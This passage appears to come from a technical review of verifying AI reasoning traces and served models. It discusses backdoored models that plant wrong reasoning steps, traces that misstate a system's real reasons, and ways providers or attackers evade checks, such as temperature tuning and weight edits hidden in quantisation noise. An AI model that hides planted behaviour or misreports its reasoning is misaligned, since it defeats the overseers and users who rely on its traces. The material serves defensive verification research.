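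These scores probably make all the checkers look better than they are. Guo and colleagues had two frontier models review the labels and kept only the traces on which both agreed. This removes many of the borderline steps a checker would meet in practice. Even so, the trained Qwen3-4B fully passed only 90.6% of the sound arithmetic traces.

### Honest mistakes and planted ones

A wrong step in a trace doesn't show what caused the error. Suppose one model writes "813 + 125 = 938" because an attacker trained it to add whenever a certain phrase appears. Another writes the same thing because it misread "fewer" as "more". A third wrote "813 − 125 = 688", but someone later edited the stored trace to match the other two. The checker receives the same question, trace and answer in all three cases, so it has no basis for giving different verdicts.

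TraceGuard's training makes this ambiguity look like certainty. Part of the reward is

$$r_{\text{con}}=\mathbb{1}\big[\text{verdict}=\text{BACKDOOR}\iff\text{some step is unsupported}\big]$$

which is 1 when the verdict agrees with the step labels and 0 otherwise. The checker therefore learns to call a trace backdoored whenever it finds an unsupported step, including an honest slip. This is a cautious rule for deciding whether to use an answer, but a poor one for deciding whether to accuse someone. Suppose 200 of 10,000 traces contain an honest mistake and one contains a planted error. A perfect step checker would label all 201 as backdoored, and 200 of those accusations would be false.

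Guo and colleagues' formal definition of a backdoor separates the two, since it requires a trigger that makes the bad step almost certain. But testing for that takes more than one trace. An investigator could run the model 100 times with the suspected phrase and 100 times without it. If the model adds the bad step 95 times with the phrase and twice without it, someone probably planted the behaviour. To detect an edit to a stored trace, the investigator needs a signed copy of the original.

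The next table compares an exact check, made against a hash from the moment the model finished writing, with a perfect step checker.

| Trace | Exact check | Step checker |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and unaltered | accept | accept |
| Unaltered, with an honest mistake | accept | reject |
| Unaltered, from a backdoored model | accept | reject |
| One step faithfully reworded afterwards | reject | accept |
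| A wrong step inserted afterwards | reject | reject |
| A step deleted, but the rest still follows | reject | accept |
| Sound and unaltered, but not how the model reached its answer | accept | accept |

Running both checks would show that a trace is unaltered and that its steps follow. The last row passes both.

### An unaltered trace can still mislead

A trace is faithful if it describes how the model reached its answer. Integrity is a separate property that only requires the trace to remain as the model wrote it. The signature on a thinking block protects the text after the model writes it and before it is summarized, but doesn't cover either step. The model may have misreported its reasons in the trace, and the summary may misreport the trace.

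Guo and colleagues describe a compliance system that rejects an applicant because of a protected characteristic, such as religion, and then falsely claims that the applicant lacks a qualification. If the application shows that the person has the qualification, a step checker can find the contradiction. But suppose the applicant does lack it, and the system routinely overlooks the same gap in other applicants. Then nothing in the trace is false and the stated reason supports the rejection, so the checker would pass it, even though the system would have accepted the applicant if their religion had been different.

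One way researchers test faithfulness is to delete or corrupt part of a reasoning trace, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, that part may not have mattered, or the model may have worked it out again. A model that detects the edit could infer that it is being tested and behave differently, which would invalidate the result. Napa and colleagues found that the open models they tested rarely detected edits, which is reassuring.

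The protection on commercial models makes this kind of experiment harder for outsiders. A researcher who edits Claude's encrypted reasoning gets an error, so only Anthropic can test how Claude responds to a changed trace. Outsiders can still change the question. In the compliance case, an auditor could submit the same application twice, changing only the religion. If the system rejects one version for the missing qualification and accepts the other without mentioning the qualification, the stated reason doesn't explain the decision, even if the trace is unaltered.

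## Telling numerical noise from a substituted or altered model

A user who pays for one model may receive answers from a cheaper one. A signature on the answer doesn't rule this out, because the provider can sign whatever it sends. A verifier can rerun the promised model on the same prompt and compare the results, but honest runs of the same model often differ because of numerical noise. The verifier has to tell this benign noise from tampering, which here means passing off the output of a cheaper, altered or wrongly configured model as that of the promised one.

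Such deviations occur in practice, sometimes by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation in which some companies serving the open model Kimi K2 reached only 61% to 72% similarity to a reference version in how the model called tools. The paper also describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens, and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

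### Why the same model gives different answers

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

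GPUs, the processors that run most language models, add numbers in whatever order is fastest. A busy service processes several users' requests together in a batch, and *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how batch size affects the order. With a single request, the GPU may split a sum of four numbers between two processing units, which add two numbers each. With four requests, each unit takes whole sums and adds the numbers one after another. For the numbers 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, the three-digit machine would get 101 the first way and 100 the second. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

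Hardware also affects the numbers a model computes. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, computed a sum whose exact value is 1 and got 0.99999994 on an Nvidia A100 GPU and 0.99999905 on an H100. Such differences usually don't change which word the model picks, but they can when two words are almost equally likely. Asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, the same Qwen model gave "Yes" a probability of 38% on one combination of hardware and software and 56% on another, so its answer changed from no to yes.

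Once two runs differ by one word, the rest of their text can differ too. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of a large Qwen model on the same prompt produced 80 different texts, even though the software always chose the most likely token. A verifier who demanded identical text would reject many honest providers.

### Replaying the provider's random choices

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, compares the provider's text with a trusted run one token at a time. It relies on the way most software picks tokens. The model gives each possible next token $i$ a score $\ell_i$, called a logit. The software adds a random number $g_i$ to each one, scaled by the temperature $T$, which controls how random the choices are:

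$$z_i=\ell_i+T\,g_i$$

It then writes the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone with the same seed can generate them again.

The provider and verifier first agree on the model, its settings and the seed. After the provider writes its answer, the verifier feeds the prompt and the whole answer into a trusted copy of the model, which computes the logits for every position in one pass. This is faster than generating the answer again. It also prevents one different token from making the later text diverge, because the trusted copy computes the logits at each position from the provider's text instead of its own.

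At each position, the verifier adds the shared random numbers and finds the token $\hat t$ that the trusted copy would have written. If the provider wrote $t^*$, its divergence score is

$$\delta=z_{\hat t}-z_{t^*}$$

The score is zero if the provider's token matches the verifier's. Suppose the verifier's totals are 2.30 for "overcast", 2.29 for "grey" and 0.80 for "windy". If the provider wrote "grey", the score is 0.01, which rounding noise could easily explain. If it wrote "windy", the score is 1.50, which is much harder to attribute to noise. The verifier caps very large scores, averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

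The averaging is necessary because most individual tokens don't help distinguish an honest run from a wrong configuration. Honest runs agree on over 98% of tokens, but a slightly wrong configuration often agrees on more than 95%. Karvonen and colleagues measure how well the averages separate the two using the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from the wrong configuration scores higher than a randomly chosen honest batch. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

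One deviation they tested was quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computing time. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models. The figures in brackets cover only thresholds that keep false alarms below 1%, and are scaled so that 0.5 still means random guessing.

| Tokens in the batch | 4-bit instead of 16-bit weights | 8-bit storage of earlier context | Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
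|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 (0.792) | 0.832 (0.537) | 0.528 (0.499) |
| 300 | 0.999 (0.977) | 0.922 (0.587) | 0.556 (0.498) |
| 1,000 | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.979 (0.718) | 0.624 (0.498) |
| 10,000 | 1.000 (1.000) | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.769 (0.498) |

Token-DiFR detects 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, but a verifier who can tolerate few false alarms needs closer to 1,000. It did not detect the small temperature change even with 10,000 tokens.

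### Which set-ups count as honest

The temperature change was hard to detect because the honest runs came from two types of GPU, and the differences between the two types were about as large as the effect of the temperature change. When the provider and verifier used the same GPU type and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

Checking more tokens averages out random noise, but much of the difference between set-ups is systematic. Wimbauer and colleagues identified the GPU type and the main software components from a model's answers alone, with perfect accuracy across 30 set-ups when the temperature was zero. For one model, 113 prompts were enough. A sensitive enough check would therefore also flag an honest provider that used a different GPU, unless the verifier had included that GPU when setting the threshold.

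The verifier has to decide which differences to accept, just as the designer of a reference channel does with edits. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a second software package, from Hugging Face, caused differences about as large as those from 8-bit storage, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the main honest group. They say users must decide whether such differences are acceptable.

They also tried the method on five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B to the public. They set the temperature to zero, which removes randomness from sampling, so they didn't need a shared seed. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's were close to the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older conversation template, which probably explains much of their difference. A high score shows that something differs from the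 reference, but the cause may be a harmless setting.

### What a cheating provider could do

A provider that knew about these spot checks could run the promised model only at temperature zero and a cheaper one otherwise. Checking ordinary traffic requires shared seeds and the model's weights, so outsiders can use Token-DiFR on open models, but only the developer can use it on a closed one.

The shared seed makes cheating harder because it usually leaves only one valid token at each position. A simpler check needs no seed and only measures how improbable the provider's tokens are, on average, under the promised model. A dishonest provider can match that average in many ways. Karvonen and colleagues did so by adjusting the temperature of a quantised model, which made the simpler check little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the quantised model.

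Averaging suits faults that affect much of a provider's output, such as quantisation, but a single changed dose would barely affect an average over thousands of honest tokens. Most software excludes very unlikely tokens before choosing one, so a verifier could look for individual tokens that the trusted copy would have excluded. If the model was sure of "5", then "50" would probably be among them. However, the trusted copy also excluded about 0.04% of the tokens in honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B. If these occur independently, an honest answer of 500 tokens has about an 18% chance of containing at least one ($1-0.9996^{500}$). The verifier would then have to distinguish tokens that fell just below the cutoff from those that were never plausible.

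### Fingerprints of a model's internal state

Two models can write the same token after quite different calculations. Karvonen and colleagues' second method, Activation-DiFR, compares the calculations directly. For each token, a model produces a list of thousands of internal numbers, called activations. Sending them all would take too much data, so the provider multiplies the list $a$ by a random matrix $P$ to get a much shorter list, such as 8 numbers. The verifier does the same with the activations $\hat a$ from its trusted copy and measures the distance

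$$d=\lVert Pa-P\hat a\rVert_2$$

Random matrices of this kind approximately preserve distances, so a large difference between the full lists usually remains large between the short ones. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantisation with an AUC of 0.9997, or 0.985 when the false alarm rate was limited to 1%. This method doesn't need a shared seed, but the provider has to change its software to record and send the fingerprints.

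Activation fingerprints don't show that the model chose the words. A provider could change "5 mg" to "50 mg", run the promised model over the altered text and send a valid fingerprint. This would be a false acceptance. The method still deters a provider that wants to save money, because producing the fingerprint requires running the expensive model.

### Auditing a closed model

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to audit providers that keep their weights secret. Honest runs differ from each other, so the audit compares each run with an idealised one that uses exact arithmetic. In practice, this reference run uses 32-bit numbers, which are far more precise than the 16-bit or 8-bit numbers providers normally use.

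The provider publishes a hash that commits it to the full-precision model. As it answers each request, it records the logits behind every token and sends the user a hash of the record. An auditor sends requests that look like any other user's, then reveals its identity after receiving an answer and demands a proof. To produce the proof, the provider runs the full-precision model on the same tokens and measures how far the recorded probabilities are from that model's at each step. The auditor learns these distances but not the weights.

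The measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of probabilities. If the ideal run gives "5" a probability of 90% and "50" a probability of 10%, and the recorded run gives 75% and 25%, the distance is 0.15. Honest runs rarely exceed 0.1, as the shares below show:

| Promised model | 16-bit, as promised | 8-bit instead | Smaller model instead |
|---|---|---|---|
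| LLaMA3-70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0066% | 1.6% | not tested |

The difference is clear over thousands of answers but not within a single one. Guo and colleagues set a threshold to keep false alarms below an estimated 1 in 100,000 requests. It detected only 1.3% to 10.3% of individual 8-bit answers, but 42% to 99% of answers from a smaller model. The false-alarm rate is an extrapolation, since they tested only a few thousand requests and none of the honest ones raised an alarm.

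Low detection rates are enough if the auditor can repeat the test. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the auditor detects 1% of the dishonest answers. Each audit then has a 0.1% chance of catching the provider, and 3,000 audits have about a 95% chance. But random audits offer almost no protection against a provider that alters a few answers for one customer. Guo and colleagues assume that the provider is trying to save money or overcharge, and so must cheat often to make it worthwhile.

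Recording the logits reduced the number of tokens served per second by at most 1%. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the original answer, which is practical only because so few requests need one. The prototype ran the proofs inside a protected area of a processor, so the auditor has to trust that hardware. Purely mathematical proofs don't require this trust, but Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that one such system would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. In *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the provider instead proves selected parts of the calculation. This added less than 1% to the running time on LLaMA2 but gives only a statistical guarantee about the answer.

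### Identifying a model from its summaries

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks which model the provider ran by using the summaries that some services show in place of hidden reasoning. Its system, SUMMARK, gives each model its own watermark. An auditor assigns each model a secret set of words, about 30% of the vocabulary, and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words more often in its summaries. The provider has to agree to use the add-on.

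To check a summary $s$ of $T$ tokens, the auditor counts the tokens $C_m(s)$ that belong to the promised model $m$'s set and calculates

$$Z_m(s)=\frac{C_m(s)-\mu_m(T)}{\sigma_m(T)}$$

where $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the average and standard deviation in that model's genuine summaries. Suppose genuine summaries of a certain length contain 60 of the model's words on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A summary with 58 scores −0.4 and passes. One with 35 scores −5, which suggests that another model wrote it.

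Zhang and colleagues tested four small models, with the false alarm rate held to 1%. On mathematics problems, SUMMARK detected at least 99.6% of substitutions for every pair of models. It still detected at least 99.5% after sentences were shuffled, words were deleted or the summary was cut short. Bilingual rewriting, which replaces the words themselves, reduced detection to 79.0% on average and 57.4% in the worst case. A service that translates its summaries for users could therefore damage the evidence without trying to hide anything.

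The researchers also tried to make a substitute pass as the promised model. Estimating the secret words from published summaries worked at most 21.6% of the time, while training the substitute on examples of the promised model's summaries worked up to 62.9% of the time. SUMMARK flagged quantised 8-bit versions of three models at least 91.6% of the time, but flagged the 8-bit version of the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, only 3.6% to 44.5% of the time, depending on the subject.

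Even a genuine watermark applies only to the summary, so a provider could have a cheap model answer the question and the promised model write the summary. A different model may also write the summary for legitimate reasons, as it does for Claude.

### How much tampering build noise can hide

People who run a model on their own computer have the model file, but it may not be the one the developer signed. Developers usually release 16-bit weights, and other people publish 4-bit versions that fit on a laptop. Quantisation is benign here because the user has agreed to it, but it is tampering when a provider has promised 16-bit weights.

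A user can check a 4-bit file by quantising the signed weights again and comparing the results. But *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) found that honest rebuilds often differ. The software divides the weights into blocks and stores a scale for each block and a short code for each weight, whose product approximates the weight. It searches for the scale that causes the least error. Some processors combine a multiplication and an addition into one step and round once, while others round after each operation. The difference in rounding can change which scale the search selects.

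When Liu and Tsai rebuilt a 4-bit model with 1.5 billion weights on a different kind of processor, 0.22% of the weights changed. The median change was 0.014 standard deviations of the weights, compared with 0.27 when a weight's code was altered by one step. Liu and Tsai therefore counted the weights that differed by more than 0.1 standard deviations. They defined the detection floor as the smallest share of altered weights that this count could separate from the noise of an honest rebuild with an AUC of at least 0.99 in every trial.

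| Format | Detection floor |
|---|---|
| Q4_K (4-bit) | 0.02% |
| Q5_K (5-bit) | 0.005% |
| Q6_K (6-bit) | 0.05% |
| IQ4_XS (4-bit) | 0.005% |

These floors apply when the verifier knows the build environment (the processor, the compiler and their settings) that produced the file. None of the 198 popular model repositories that Liu and Tsai surveyed recorded it, so a verifier usually has to allow for several possible environments. In the 4-bit format, the share of weights that differed by more than 0.1 standard deviations without any tampering ranged from 0.018% to 0.19%, depending on the pair of environments.

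To avoid false rejections, the verifier must set the threshold above the noisiest honest environment. An attacker can then build the file in the quietest one and use up the difference. If $n_E$ is the share of weights that honestly differ in environment $E$, the attacker's room is about

$$\max_E n_E-\min_E n_E$$

Accepting another environment can increase the attacker's room to alter weights but never reduce it. Here that room is 0.19% minus 0.018%, or about 0.17%. The model has 1.1 billion weights in the 4-bit format, so the attacker can alter almost 2 million of them. If the verifier knows the environment, the floor of 0.02% lets the attacker alter only about 200,000.

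A well-chosen edit can succeed with much smaller changes. Liu and Tsai kept every change below 0.1 standard deviations and altered only the weights that represent a single word. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their statistical checks detected the edit, including one that measured the largest single change. The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

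Removing the noise is a better defence. In the main test, a compiler setting that turns off the combined step made the outputs identical on both kinds of processor, with almost no effect on the model's quality. A verifier can then compare hashes, and any edit to the file causes a mismatch. The publisher still has to disclose the exact recipe and supply the calibration data used to choose the scales, because Liu and Tsai could not reproduce that data exactly. An exact rebuild also doesn't help if the signed 16-bit weights are themselves malicious.

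### The cost of removing the noise

Providers can also remove much of the numerical noise from running a model by making the GPU add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A verifier with the same model and set-up could then rerun the request and require an exact match, leaving no margin of error for a cheating provider to exploit.

The main drawback is slower generation. Zhao and colleagues measured a mode of this kind in vLLM, a popular program for serving models, and found that it reduced the number of tokens served per second by up to 74%. Writing one token for each of 32 requests took 88.4 milliseconds instead of 19.4. The mode can also slow service for customers who don't need repeatable answers. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request in a batch of 11 required them, the speed of the whole batch fell by 56%. It proposes generating text the fast way and then checking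 it with a repeatable calculation, so that the check adds work only for the requests that need it.

Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, keeps most of the fast methods but always gives them a batch of the same size. It processes each prompt separately, then fills empty places in the batch with dummy entries while the model generates its output. CoRun reduced the 88.4-millisecond step to 32.6 milliseconds and served 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's repeatable mode. The dummy entries waste computing time when there are few requests. With one active request, CoRun was slower than vLLM's mode when it filled the batch to more than 64 places.

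*EigenAI* (2026) reports a much smaller slowdown, about 1.8% more time per answer, on one generation of Nvidia GPUs with fixed software. The systems and workloads in these tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the large slowdown in vLLM may be avoidable.

Some modes that are meant to be repeatable still produce differences. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared logits from vLLM's repeatable mode bit by bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, all 784 comparisons matched. With Gemma3-4B, some failed in every kind of test. When the software split a prompt into pieces of different sizes, none of the 90 comparisons matched. Another test compared logits computed while the model wrote a text with logits computed while it read the same text back. In one configuration, only 5 of 384 pairs matched. Token-DiFR's verifier reads the text back the same way, so in that configuration a version of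 its check that required exact matches would have rejected almost every token's logits from an honest provider.

Qin and colleagues built a serving program, also called Vosti, and used computer-checked proofs to show that batching and similar choices can't change its results if the compiler and GPU behave as expected. Its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's repeatable mode, but more slowly than vLLM's ordinary mode. They point out that a program that always returned zeros would pass every comparison, so repeatable results aren't necessarily correct.

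These guarantees also depend on fixed hardware and software. If an honest provider moves a request from an A100 to an H100, the answer may fail an exact comparison unless the verifier has an H100 with the same software. Karvonen and colleagues therefore expect statistical checks to remain necessary for services that use a mix of GPUs and software.
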